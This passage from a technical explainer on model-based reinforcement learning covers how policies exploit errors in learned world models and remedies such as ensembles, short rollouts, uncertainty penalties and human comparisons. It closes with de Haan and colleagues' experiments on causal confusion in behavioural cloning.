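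This probably happened because disagreement between networks does not reveal an error they all share. The networks trained on the same badly scaled targets, so they could all predict a reward near zero. M2AC's penalty would then lower a reward that was already too low. The test used one task, one-step rollouts and little tuning, so such filters may still help against other errors.

### Was the gap fundamental?

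In their first paper, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil asked whether the difference between the two collections of tasks was fundamental and whether modern techniques could remove it. They answered, "yes they are fundamental, and no we cannot". Their follow-up shows that this answer was too strong for MBPO, because two small changes removed most of the complete failures.

The first paper reports 441 training runs with 174 combinations of settings, none of which worked consistently. The settings included network size, learning rate and the amount of generated data. These results seemed to rule out a simple fix, but the search did not test changes to the scale of the targets or to whether the model predicted changes in state or next states.

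The first paper also says that its results do not challenge the theory behind Dyna, and it notes that DreamerV3, another Dyna-style algorithm, performs very well on the DeepMind tasks. *Can we hop in general?* adds that TD-MPC2, a different model-based method, does well on DeepMind's hopper. The evidence therefore does not support a general limit on learning from world models.

Some of the original finding still stands. The follow-up did not apply the repairs to ALM, whose model works differently, so ALM's failures may have another cause. MBPO also still does not solve the hopper tasks, and the test with a perfect model suggests that better predictions alone would not always make MBPO more efficient than SAC.

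### Better predictions without better control

In MBPO's model, a single loss can hide the error that matters most. Lambert, Amos and colleagues had described the general problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Engineers train a model to predict the next state accurately but use it to earn reward, and improving one does not necessarily improve the other. A model may use capacity on states the agent never needs, or make a small error at the one moment when a correct action is essential.

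One experiment used 1,000 models of Cartpole, in which a moving cart has to balance a pole, and 2,400 of HalfCheetah, a running robot, and compared each model's accuracy with the reward a planner earned using it. On data from expert behaviour, which covers the states that matter for the task, planners tended to earn more with more accurate models, though with many exceptions. On data spread across the whole range of states, there was no clear relationship between accuracy and reward.

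In another experiment, they searched for an accurate model that led to poor control. They started with a Cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward while penalising any loss of accuracy on held-out data. The reward fell to 98, although the model's accuracy improved slightly. The planned actions were similar to before except at one moment, when a small change in the prediction had a large effect.

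This shows that two models with nearly the same accuracy can lead to very different control performance, but not that ordinary training often produces the worse model. It also does not show that the planner exploited the model's errors, because Lambert and colleagues do not report the predicted reward for the planner's chosen actions. The planner might have chosen a bad action because the model overestimated its reward, or passed over a good one because the model underestimated its reward.

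One attempt to reduce the mismatch gave more weight to training examples near an expert's path. This weighting helped the planner learn Cartpole from less data, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. Focusing the training too narrowly on that path also made the planner worse, because small deviations then took it to states the model had not learned.

Accuracy still matters, and the survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes its relationship to performance as highly nuanced. Some studies find that increasing accuracy further still improves control, but by less and less. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) extends the earlier finding to models that predict a compressed representation of the next image.

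*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) shows how the mismatch can affect the choice of a model. It compared three trained versions of one world model on a two-room navigation task. The version with the lowest one-step error was the worst at reaching distant goals. One possible reason is that its sharper predictions led the planner to choose nearly maximal actions, which carried no penalty until the end of the plan. But the versions also received different amounts of past information, and three versions are too few to tell whether that or accuracy made the difference.

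## Tests of methods for preventing exploitation

Improving a model's average accuracy does not reliably improve control, so most remedies for model exploitation are designed to stop the policy from exploiting the model's errors rather than to eliminate them. An agent can train on several models at once, keep its imagined rollouts short, avoid uncertain predictions, or keep checking its policy in the real environment. A more recent approach uses human judgements to correct the model.

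Researchers have tested these methods mostly on simulated robots and often report only the real return. A higher real return shows that a method helps, but researchers need to compare it with the predicted return to show that the method works by reducing exploitation.

### Training on several models

An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same task. Their predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ where data are scarce, so the difference between them serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would reduce.

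Kurutach and colleagues trained an agent with a single learned model on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. By the end of each round of practice, the predicted return had risen but the real return had fallen, even though the agent collected new real data before every round. Their 2018 method, ME-TRPO, uses an ensemble of models instead.

In ME-TRPO, the models start from different random weights and receive the data in different orders. At each step of an imagined rollout, the algorithm picks one model at random to predict the next state. After every five policy updates, it tests the policy in each model, and it continues the round of updates only while the policy is improving in more than 70% of them.

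The invented door from the Dyna example shows why this helps. The door leads directly to the goal, so it is worth 1 in a model that contains it, while the real route is worth 0.81. Suppose that one of five models contains the door and the other four have a wall there. Trying the door, and taking the real route if that fails, is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.78, so the agent does better to take the real route at once. If two of the five models contain the door, trying it is worth about 0.84, and the agent will exploit the error again.

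Kurutach and colleagues compared ensembles of 1, 5, 10 and 20 models. Real performance improved with the number of models, especially on HalfCheetah and on Ant, a four-legged robot. With five models, picking a new one at random for each step was the most reliable way to use them across tasks. Using the average or median prediction did not prevent overfitting, and performance on HalfCheetah fell late in training. Averaging probably failed because the average of several models is still a single fixed model, with errors the agent can exploit.

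The first comparison is good evidence that ensembles help, because only the number of models changed. However, the tasks lasted 100 or 200 steps instead of the usual 1,000, so errors had less time to accumulate. An ensemble also doesn't protect against an error that all its members share, such as the near-zero rewards that MBPO's networks predicted on humanoid-stand.

### Short rollouts from real states

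MBPO, the algorithm that Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, combines an ensemble with short rollouts. It works as follows:

1. Create a policy, an ensemble of models, an empty store for real transitions and another for imagined ones.
2. Train the models on the real transitions collected so far.
3. Take one action in the real environment and store the result.
4. Draw many states at random from the real store. From each, run the current policy in the ensemble for k steps, picking a model at random for each step, and store the imagined transitions.
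5. Update the policy and critic on the imagined transitions, typically 20 to 40 times, using the model-free algorithm SAC.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a set number of times, then return to step 2.

Each k-step rollout starts from a real state, so prediction errors can accumulate over at most k steps, even in a 1,000-step task. The many short rollouts still give the agent a lot of practice.

On Ant, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. MBPO learned Hopper from the equivalent of 14 minutes of real-time experience and Walker2d from 40 minutes. The extra updates alone do not explain this speed, because SAC learned only slightly faster than usual when Janner and colleagues gave it a similar number of updates per real step but no imagined data.

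They also varied the rollout length on Hopper. The best schedule increased it from 1 step to 15 during training, but a constant length of 1 kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but produced a worse policy than shorter ones. At 500 steps, the model was too inaccurate for the agent to learn effectively.

*When to Trust Your Model*, which introduced MBPO, tested for exploitation by running a trained Hopper policy in both the model and the real environment. The returns were highly correlated. Across all the tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return, whereas exploitation would produce an overestimate. This is fairly direct evidence that MBPO's policies did not gain from model errors on these benchmarks. It does not show that MBPO's short rollouts were responsible, because the method also uses an ensemble and keeps collecting real data.

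Short rollouts cannot stop an agent from exploiting a model error in the first few steps. If the invented door is next to a recorded state, the agent can reach it in one imagined move. Short rollouts also make the agent more dependent on its critic, which is how the edge-of-reach problem arises.

### Stopping a rollout where the models disagree

Using a fixed rollout length assumes the model is equally reliable everywhere. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, propose stopping each rollout when the ensemble's disagreement passes a threshold. Their algorithm, MACURA, can roll out up to 10 steps in familiar areas but stop immediately elsewhere. It measures disagreement between each pair of models, using the next state each model predicts and the variance it assigns to that prediction.

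The algorithm updates the threshold in each round of training. It computes the 95th percentile of the models' disagreement at the first step of all rollouts, averages this value over all rounds so far, and multiplies the average by a factor ξ that the engineer chooses. With ξ = 1, it stops roughly one rollout in 20 at the first step. Because the threshold is relative to the models' disagreement, it allows much less certain predictions early in training, when the models disagree about most things, than it does later.

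MACURA learned faster than MBPO on most tasks, particularly Ant and Humanoid, and often matched or beat SAC's final performance. It also outperformed the older M2AC, which filters imagined transitions by ranking them instead of using a threshold. In the main comparison, however, MACURA added random noise to its actions when exploring the real environment, while MBPO and M2AC did not. Without that noise, MACURA did substantially worse on Humanoid, so some of its advantage came from exploration.

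In a separate test on Humanoid, Frauenknecht and colleagues replaced only MACURA's stopping rule, using M2AC's ranking instead. Performance fell substantially, which is better evidence that the rule itself helps. The uncertainty measure mattered even more, since training diverged when they replaced it with M2AC's.

Training also became unstable when ξ was too high, which they attribute to model exploitation. It was unstable too when ξ was too low, which made the filtering stricter. They suspect that the few remaining transitions were too similar to each other, so the critic overfitted.

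### Penalising uncertainty in offline learning

An agent that trains offline cannot test a doubtful prediction, so many offline methods make the agent pessimistic about uncertain areas. Two methods from 2020 do this in different ways. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, reduce the reward in proportion to the uncertainty:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u(s, a) is the estimated model error for action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, any policy's penalised return is a lower bound on its real return. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and u bounds the total variation distance, λ = γ/(1 − γ) is large enough.

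Yu and colleagues also prove that if training finds the best policy under the penalised reward, its real return is at least

J(π) − 2λU(π)

for every policy π, where U(π) is the discounted sum of u along π's rollouts in the model. The trained policy should therefore do about as well as any policy that stays in well-understood areas, including the one that collected the data. The guarantee is weak for a policy that enters uncertain areas, however good that policy is.

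Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a cut-off instead. They add an absorbing state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and which costs it κ on every step. The modified model is:

- If (s, a) is known, the next state follows the learned model.
- If (s, a) is unknown, the next state is HALT.

In MOReL's theory, a state-action pair is known only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be at most α. In practice, MOReL trains four models and treats a pair as unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a threshold.

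To see the difference, suppose the invented door leads to the square beside the goal instead of the goal itself. Going through it is then worth 0.9 in the model, and the real route is still worth 0.81. No policy in this maze can return more than 1, so λ = γ = 0.9 is enough. Let u be 0 on familiar moves, let MOReL treat any move with u above 0.1 as unknown, and let κ be 1. An unknown move is then worth 0 + 0.9 × (−10), or −9.

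| Choice at the start | Real return | Return in the original model | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar route | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Invented door, u = 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | −9 |
| Real but unfamiliar door, u = 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.63 | −9 |
| Invented door, u = 0.05 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.9 |

Both methods reject the first invented door, but they also reject the real one, so the agent loses 0.09 on every trip. In the last row, the models all predict an invented door with high confidence, so both agents walk into the wall. The lower bound fails there because u is much smaller than the true error.

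The practical version of MOPO sets u to the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicts for its own output, which is not guaranteed to bound the model error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes MOPO-style penalties as typically based on ensemble disagreement, which Yu and colleagues tested as an alternative. The two measures can differ because models that accurately predict the distribution of a random outcome will agree with each other but still predict a high standard deviation.

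### Tests of the penalty and the absorbing state

Yu and colleagues tested the penalty on recorded data in four tasks. Two used standard datasets, and the other two required new behaviour. In one, HalfCheetah had to jump, although the data showed it learning to run. In the other, Ant had to run at a 30-degree angle, although it was rewarded during data collection for running straight ahead. The table gives average real returns, and its last column gives the returns when the penalty used the model's true error.

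| Task | No penalty | Ensemble disagreement | Predicted standard deviation | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mixed data | 6,409 | 6,449 | 6,406 | 6,984 |
| Walker2d, mixed data | 1,421 | 1,924 | 1,916 | – |
| HalfCheetah, jumping | −981 | 3,577 | 4,017 | 3,819 |
| Ant, running at an angle | 19 | 2,256 | 2,531 | – |

The penalty made no difference on the first dataset but was essential on Ant. It also appeared essential for jumping, although returns without it varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 5,625). These results would be expected if the penalty prevents exploitation, since both tasks required the agent to leave the familiar data. But the experiments measured only real return, and Sims and colleagues' later work suggests that such penalties may also help by keeping the agent away from overestimated values.

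An agent trained with MOPO's pessimistic penalty could still go beyond the behavior in its recorded data. On the jumping task, it scored more than twice as high as the best recorded episode (1,809), and on the angle task it slightly exceeded the best recorded score (2,312). The Ant agent failed at 60 and 90 degrees, however, though it nearly matched the best recorded score at 45 degrees.

MOPO scored higher than MBPO on 11 of 12 standard datasets from D4RL, a benchmark for offline learning. The exception was a Hopper dataset that mixed expert and mediocre data. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO 56.0 on that dataset, both far below the 111.9 scored by plain behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions instead of training in a learned model.

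Kidambi and colleagues tested exploitation more directly. They trained a policy in a learned model with no safeguard. The policy improved at first, often to the level of the best model-free offline methods, but after a few hundred updates its real return fell quickly on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. When they added HALT, the real return rose almost steadily.

They also compared the return in the pessimistic model with the real return throughout training. The two moved closely together, and the model's return never substantially exceeded the real one. The theory guarantees less than this. If the starting states are known, the theorem limits the pessimistic model's overestimate of a return to 2γRα/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward or penalty per step. With γ = 0.99, α = 0.01 and R = 1, that limit is 198, almost the entire range of possible returns from −100 to 100.

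On the D4RL datasets, MOReL's average score was 64.4 and MOPO's was 36.6. MOPO scored higher on all four HalfCheetah datasets, and MOReL scored higher on the other eight. The two methods also train their policies with different algorithms, so these results don't isolate the effect of using a cut-off rather than a penalty. In principle, a penalty lets the agent take a few risky steps to reach familiar states, which MOReL's HALT state prevents.

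### The cost of avoiding unfamiliar behaviour

How much a pessimistic agent can learn depends on what its data cover. When Kidambi and colleagues trained MOReL on Ant data from a partially trained policy, the return was 3,663. With the same amount of data from a random policy, it was 1,001. On Hopper, the corresponding returns were 3,642 and 2,354. Some of this loss is unavoidable for any offline method, since data that never include a useful behaviour provide little evidence that it works.

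The avoidable loss comes from rejecting correct predictions. Kidambi and colleagues acknowledge that MOReL can label a state and action unknown even where the model is accurate, because the agent cannot guarantee that it is. This matters less if the uncertainty estimate tracks the model's error rather than just distance from the data. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that common penalties identify inaccurate predictions well but are less accurate at identifying unfamiliar states and actions. It also found that error does not always grow with distance from the data. Some imagined transitions are therefore both unfamiliar and correct, and a good penalty would not penalize them.

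Stopping a rollout must also be bad enough for the agent to deter it. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends rollouts in uncertain regions, which is equivalent to a HALT state with a reward of zero. This deters the agent when it could otherwise expect a positive return. In a maze that subtracts one point per move and gives no reward at the goal, entering an uncertain region would end the penalties, so the agent would seek it out unless the designer adjusted the value of stopping.

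### Collecting fresh data

As with Dyna's invented door, an optimistic error leads the agent to test it in the real environment, and the result corrects the model. One round of real interaction is rarely enough, because the agent may then exploit the next most attractive error. If a maze model contains ten invented doors that all look better than the real route, the agent may have to try all ten before it takes that route.

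Kurutach and colleagues tested the most cautious use of real data, ending each round of practice as soon as the policy's real performance stopped improving. This should have prevented exploitation, but the final policies were worse than when the team used the ensemble to decide when to stop. The cautious policies probably explored too little, so the model learned less. Fresh data can also fail to help. In Kieto's battle-arena game, the policy collapsed even though the world model trained continually on the latest games.

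The Dreamer series contains the best-known agents that learn largely in imagination. DreamerV3, the agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), trains its policy on imagined rollouts but keeps acting in the real environment, so its model gets fresh data on the current policy's behaviour. It learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. These results show that policies trained largely in imagination can transfer to many environments, but they do not separate the effect of fresh data from that of the other parts of the system.

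Dreamer 4 trains its policy by behavioural cloning on recorded Minecraft play, then improves it by reinforcement learning inside the world model. The second stage collects no new real experience to correct the model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* nevertheless reports that this stage raised success rates in the real game, with larger gains over the cloned agents on harder milestones, and that the agent reached the milestones faster.

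A more accurate model probably explains part of this success. Earlier Minecraft models changed the item in the player's hand or generated structures the player had never built, whereas Dreamer 4's model accurately simulates a wide range of the game's mechanics. Starting from a policy that already imitated the recorded play competently may also have kept training in the model close to situations in the recordings. Success rates in the real game show that this training was useful overall, but the policy may still have exploited some of the model's errors.

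### Asking which rollout is more realistic

*RENEW* repairs the world model instead of steering the policy away from the model's errors. People compare two segments imagined by the model and choose the more realistic one. Bhamidipaty and colleagues argue that people who could not demonstrate a task can still see that an object should not pass through a wall.

The model's log-likelihood for a segment σ is the sum of the log-probabilities it gives to each predicted transition:

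ℓ(σ) = Σ log T̂(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The difference between two log-likelihoods determines the probability that segment σ⁰ is the more realistic one:

P(σ⁰ ≻ σ¹) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(σ¹) − ℓ(σ⁰)))

Training then minimises the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction, summed over all comparisons:

L = −Σ [(1 − y) log P(σ⁰ ≻ σ¹) + y log P(σ¹ ≻ σ⁰)]

The label y is 0 if the judge chose σ⁰ and 1 if the judge chose σ¹. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.8 to passing through a wall and 0.2 to being stopped by it. If the judge chooses being stopped, P for that choice is 0.2 and the loss is about 1.61. Training lowers the loss by raising this probability. When it reaches 0.8, the loss is about 0.22.

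Preferences carry little information, so choosing useful comparisons is important. RENEW trains three models and picks starting states more often where the models disagree. It then collects labels, updates the models and measures their disagreement again. In the maze tests, each comparison covered a single move, and the procedure ran for three rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions before and after training on 1,600 labels.

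| Maze | Before | Comparisons chosen at random | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

RENEW has a clear advantage over random comparisons in the two smaller mazes, but the confidence intervals overlap in the larger ones. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the original model, while random comparisons made it worse.

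The program that replaced human judges had access to the true next state and picked the prediction closer to it. A person would make mistakes and might be unable to judge which of two wrong predictions is better. Even with perfect labels, a model trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to reach an error similar to that of a model trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. Preferences are therefore more promising for correcting an existing model than for training a new one.

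Bhamidipaty and colleagues did not test a planner in the repaired models, so the effect on exploitation is unknown. It cannot be inferred from the 97.2% accuracy, because the effect of the remaining errors depends on where they are: one gap in a wall is enough to create a false shortcut, even though many errors in a remote corner might never affect a plan.

### Dependence on uncertainty estimates

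Most of these remedies work only if the model's estimated uncertainty is high where its predictions are wrong. Short rollouts and fresh data do not depend on this, but they have other requirements.

| Remedy | What it requires | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, as in ME-TRPO | Models that make different mistakes | Mistakes that most of the models share |
| Short rollouts, as in MBPO | A reliable critic where rollouts end | Mistakes in the first few steps |
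| Adaptive rollouts, as in MACURA | High disagreement where the model is wrong | Mistakes on which the models agree |
| Penalty or absorbing state, as in MOPO and MOReL | An uncertainty estimate that reflects the true error | Confident mistakes |
| Fresh data | Affordable failures in the real environment | Missed opportunities, such as a missing door |
| Comparisons, as in RENEW | High uncertainty near the mistakes and judges who can see them | Confident or subtle mistakes |

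How well uncertainty matches error varies between tasks. In RENEW's tests on MountainCar and Acrobot, two continuous control problems, choosing comparisons at random gave better models than choosing them by disagreement, as long as training included enough updates. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that disagreement is a noisier measure of error in continuous environments. In a maze, two models that disagree usually predict different squares, so at least one must be wrong, whereas two predictions of a joint angle nearly always differ slightly, even when both are good enough.

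Faulty data are a harder problem because they can cause every model in an ensemble to make the same error. Tian and colleagues' two-room model learned from position labels that recorded only half of the agent's movement. An ensemble trained on those labels would probably have agreed on the wrong distance, so neither a penalty nor a stopping rule would have detected the error. Real trials would have shown that the plans failed, but retraining would not have helped without correct labels.

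## De Haan and colleagues' experiments on causal confusion

Behavioural cloning uses no world model, so a cloned policy has no model errors to exploit. It can still do well on recorded data for a reason that no longer holds once the policy acts. De Haan and colleagues pointed out that giving a cloned policy more information can therefore make it worse. An extra input that improves predictions on held-out data is an advantage in ordinary supervised learning, but in imitation learning it can also ruin the policy's behaviour.

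### The brake light in numbers

Suppose a human driver decides at every step whether to brake, and repeats the previous decision 95% of the time, whether that decision was to brake or not. A dashboard light is on if the driver braked at the previous step. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on will predict the driver's action correctly in 95% of steps, in both the training recordings and held-out ones. It will be wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking.

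When this policy drives the car, the light shows the policy's own previous action. As in the earlier example, the policy therefore never starts to brake, even if a pedestrian steps into the road.

Training can settle on the light even though the road is also in view. Suppose the network's reading of the road indicates the right action only 90% of the time. If the light is off and the road reading indicates braking, the light gives odds of 19 to 1 against braking and the road reading gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour. If misreadings are unrelated to the light, the combined odds are 19 to 9 against, so there is a 68% chance that the driver is not braking. The most accurate policy therefore follows the light whenever the two conflict, which amounts to ignoring the road. With the dashboard covered, the network can only follow its road reading. Its accuracy falls to 90%, but it now brakes at nine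 out of ten steps where braking is needed.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, argue more generally that cloning will favor a policy that copies past actions if the expert changes action less often than the best-performing policy mispredicts the expert. Here the expert changes action in 5% of steps, and the better policy is wrong in 10%. They acknowledge that the argument is not fully rigorous, since some other policy might both predict and perform well.

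### Causes and interventions

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. In de Haan and colleagues' graph, the previous state and action, written Zₜ = [Xₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁], influence the variables in the current state Xₜ. Some of those variables influence the expert's current action Aₜ, and the rest are nuisance variables.

The driver brakes for a pedestrian in the road, which turns on the light. A moment later the pedestrian is probably still there, so the driver is still braking. The past is a confounder because it influences both the light and the driver's present action. When the clone drives, its own choices replace the driver's previous actions, so the light no longer indicates what the driver would do, although a pedestrian in the road is still a reason to brake.

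The difference shows up in an intervention. If an experimenter switched the light on at random, the driver would take no notice. In the example above, the driver brakes half the time overall, so

p(brake | light on) = 0.95, but p(brake | do(light on)) = 0.5.

De Haan and colleagues argue that any distribution shift in the state can be treated as an intervention on it. A policy that correctly models p(A | do(X)), the distribution of the expert's actions when someone sets the state from outside, is therefore robust to such shifts.

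De Haan and colleagues also prove that modelling p(A | do(X)) correctly requires the right causal graph. Setting the state from outside removes every arrow into it, so the past no longer influences it. Any state variable that still affects the expert's action must have its own arrow to that action. Therefore, if two causal models agree on p(A | do(X)) for every state and action, they have the same arrows. The proof assumes faithfulness, which means the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. This rules out, for example, two influences that cancel exactly.

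A standard test for finding causes from recordings alone checks whether a variable gives any information about the action once the previous state and action, Zₜ, are known. De Haan and colleagues tried it on MountainCar, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The two state variables that were true causes shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the expert's action, and the nuisance variable shared 0.65 bits. Given Zₜ, all three figures fell below 0.03 bits, and the nuisance variable's was the highest. Someone relying on the test would have concluded that nothing in the state influenced the expert.

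It fails because the car's position and speed follow exactly from the previous state and action, so they add no information beyond Zₜ, which violates faithfulness. Many tasks have states that are at least partly predictable in this way, which is why the proposed remedy relies on interventions.

### Adding the previous action to five tasks

To test whether an extra input causes the failure, de Haan and colleagues trained policies on two versions of each task, a "confounded" version whose input included the expert's previous action and an "original" version whose input did not. The tasks were MountainCar, the one-legged robot Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The previous action added one number to the state in MountainCar and three in Hopper, which the original version replaced with random noise. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small symbol on the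 screen. The experts were agents trained by reinforcement learning, and both versions used the same demonstrations and network architecture.

All the policies reached nearly zero error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the original policies approached the expert's performance. The confounded policies needed many more demonstrations to match them, or never did. In Pong, the confounded policy had a lower validation loss than the original one but earned less reward.

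This experiment is a good diagnostic because only one input changed, which shows that adding the previous action caused the drop in performance on these tasks. De Haan and colleagues added that input on purpose, so the experiment does not measure how often such inputs occur naturally.

For evidence from a more natural setting, de Haan and colleagues reproduce the driving results mentioned earlier, which Dequan Wang and others published in 2019. The policies in that study drove in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* using an overhead view, with or without the car's recent path.

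| Measure | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The pattern is the same as in Pong, but the cause is less certain. A car's path reveals its previous actions and also contains useful information such as speed, so the policy with the path receives more than a nuisance variable. Wang's team had also perturbed the expert during data collection to reduce the effects of distribution shift, but the policy with the path still drove worse.

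### One network for every subset of inputs

The remedy has two stages. The first trains policies that rely on different inputs, and the second finds out which of them works.

With n state variables, each may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ possible graphs. MountainCar with the previous action has three variables and eight graphs. Hopper has 14 variables and 16,384 graphs, too many to train a separate policy for each. De Haan and colleagues instead train a single network:

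1. Draw a random mask G, a list of n ones and zeros.
2. Replace every state variable that has a zero in the mask with zero.
3. Give the network the masked state and the mask itself, so that it can tell a hidden variable from one whose value happens to be zero.
4. Adjust the network to predict the expert's action, and repeat with a new mask.

After training, choosing a mask turns the network into a policy that uses only the inputs in that mask. For the car, one mask gives a policy based only on the light, and another gives one based only on the road.

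This procedure needs each variable to be a separate number, but an image is a grid of pixels. So for the Atari games, the team trained another network, a β-VAE, to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers. Its training encourages each number to represent a different feature of the scene, a property called disentanglement.

### Searching for the right mask

The first way to search is to run the policies in the environment:

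1. Choose a mask at random, favouring inputs that have seemed useful so far.
2. Run that mask's policy for one episode and record the total reward.
3. Fit a linear regression to all the results so far, with one weight for each input.
4. Use the weights to update the probability of including each input, and repeat.
5. At the end, keep the most probable mask.

For instance, suppose the regression for MountainCar estimates that including the position raises the total reward by 20, including the speed raises it by 40, and including the previous action lowers it by 15. The search will then usually include the position and speed and leave out the previous action. The regression keeps the search short because it estimates n weights instead of 2ⁿ separate scores. But it treats the inputs' effects as additive, so its estimates could be wrong for two inputs that are useful only together.

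The second way is to ask the expert. The agent collects states by running policies with random masks, then picks the states where those policies disagree most. The expert gives the right action for each, and the search favours masks whose policies match those actions. A good query would be a state where the dashboard light is on but the road ahead is empty. A policy that relies on the light would brake there and one that relies on the road would not, so a single answer from the expert would be evidence against one of them.

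### Comparisons with GAIL and DAgger

After tens of episodes of running the policies on MountainCar and Hopper, rewards were close to those of the original policies. De Haan and colleagues confirmed that the search had kept the true causes and dropped the previous action.

De Haan and colleagues compared their mask search with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL trains a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the agent when that network mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. GAIL also did well on Hopper, but only after about 1,500 episodes. The comparison somewhat favours the mask search, which used the total reward of every episode, whereas GAIL does not use the task's reward.

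GAIL learned about equally well with and without the previous action in its input, so causal confusion did not seem to affect it. A conference reviewer of de Haan and colleagues' paper suggested that this is because a policy that relies on the wrong cause ends up in different states from the expert, which GAIL's discriminator can detect. Behavioural cloning has no such check because the policy never acts during training.

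Randomly hiding inputs during training, a technique called dropout, might by itself stop a network from depending on any one of them. To see how much the search added, the team also tested their trained network with nothing masked. It did better than the ordinary confounded policy on MountainCar and Hopper, but much worse than it did with the mask that the search had found.

In all three Atari games, searching by running the policies produced a better policy than the confounded one. In Pong and UpNDown, this policy matched the original policy when both used compressed images. The compression itself reduced performance somewhat. For Pong, the team checked the result visually by randomising every number in the compressed image that the search had labelled a nuisance, then reconstructing the image. The ball and paddles stayed the same, while the symbol for the previous action changed or became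 unreadable.

DAgger, the 2011 method mentioned earlier, also uses expert queries, training a clone on an expert's labels for the states the clone reaches. With the same small number of queries, the mask search got higher rewards than DAgger on MountainCar and Hopper. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. The search needs fewer because it uses queries only to identify the right mask, whereas DAgger uses them to teach the policy what to do. But the search with expert queries only partly closed the gap to the original policies, and GAIL eventually did better on Hopper.

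Expert queries did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward. The difference can be large, as with the copying policy in the car, which agrees with the driver in 95% of recorded steps. Choosing states where the policies disagree should reduce this problem, but evidently not by enough.

### How far the remedy reaches

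The search over masks depends on disentangled inputs, in which each number represents one variable. To test this, de Haan and colleagues rotated MountainCar's three-number state by a fixed random angle, so that each new number mixed position, speed and previous action. The rotation preserved all the information, but no mask could then remove the previous action without also removing some information about position and speed.

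| Search method | Separate variables | Mixed variables |
|---|---|---|
| Running policies, 30 episodes | −137 | −145 |
| Querying the expert, 20 queries | −140 | −165 |

Mixing the variables hurt both methods, but it hurt expert queries more. MountainCar has only three variables, though, and a camera image contains far more to separate. Wen and colleagues tried De Haan and colleagues' approach as a baseline on their own image-based tasks and found that it did not scale to them.

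Unlike behavioural cloning, the remedy also needs either a reward signal or an expert who can answer questions. A reviewer of de Haan and colleagues' paper pointed out that running half-trained policies could be dangerous in the real world. In the car example, the search would have to try policies that never brake to learn that they are bad. The reviewer also noted that people may struggle to say what they would do in a situation presented out of context. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, avoid both requirements by varying the state in which each demonstration starts, though they tested this only on two simple control tasks.

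When the search uses rewards, it looks for the mask with the highest reward, which is not necessarily the causal mask. It would keep a nuisance variable that happened to help in the training environment. On MountainCar and Hopper, where the causal mask was known, it was also the mask with the highest reward.

The experiments are also limited because the nuisance variable was planted. Another reviewer asked whether the lesson was just to leave previous actions out of the input. That would have been enough in these five tasks, but it is not a general solution. An expert may have good reason to consider the previous action, for example to avoid jerky steering, and a policy can also work out past actions from other inputs.

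Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, found signs that clones copy earlier actions even when no misleading input has been deliberately added. They trained clones to control six simulated robots from two successive observations, then trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. In every task, the network predicted the clone's actions more accurately than the expert's. On Hopper, the mean squared error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. This suggests that the clones were copying earlier actions, although a clone that merely smoothed out random variation in the expert's actions would also be more predictable. The clones whose actions were most predictable relative to the expert's also tended to earn the least reward.

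### The objection that nothing is confounded

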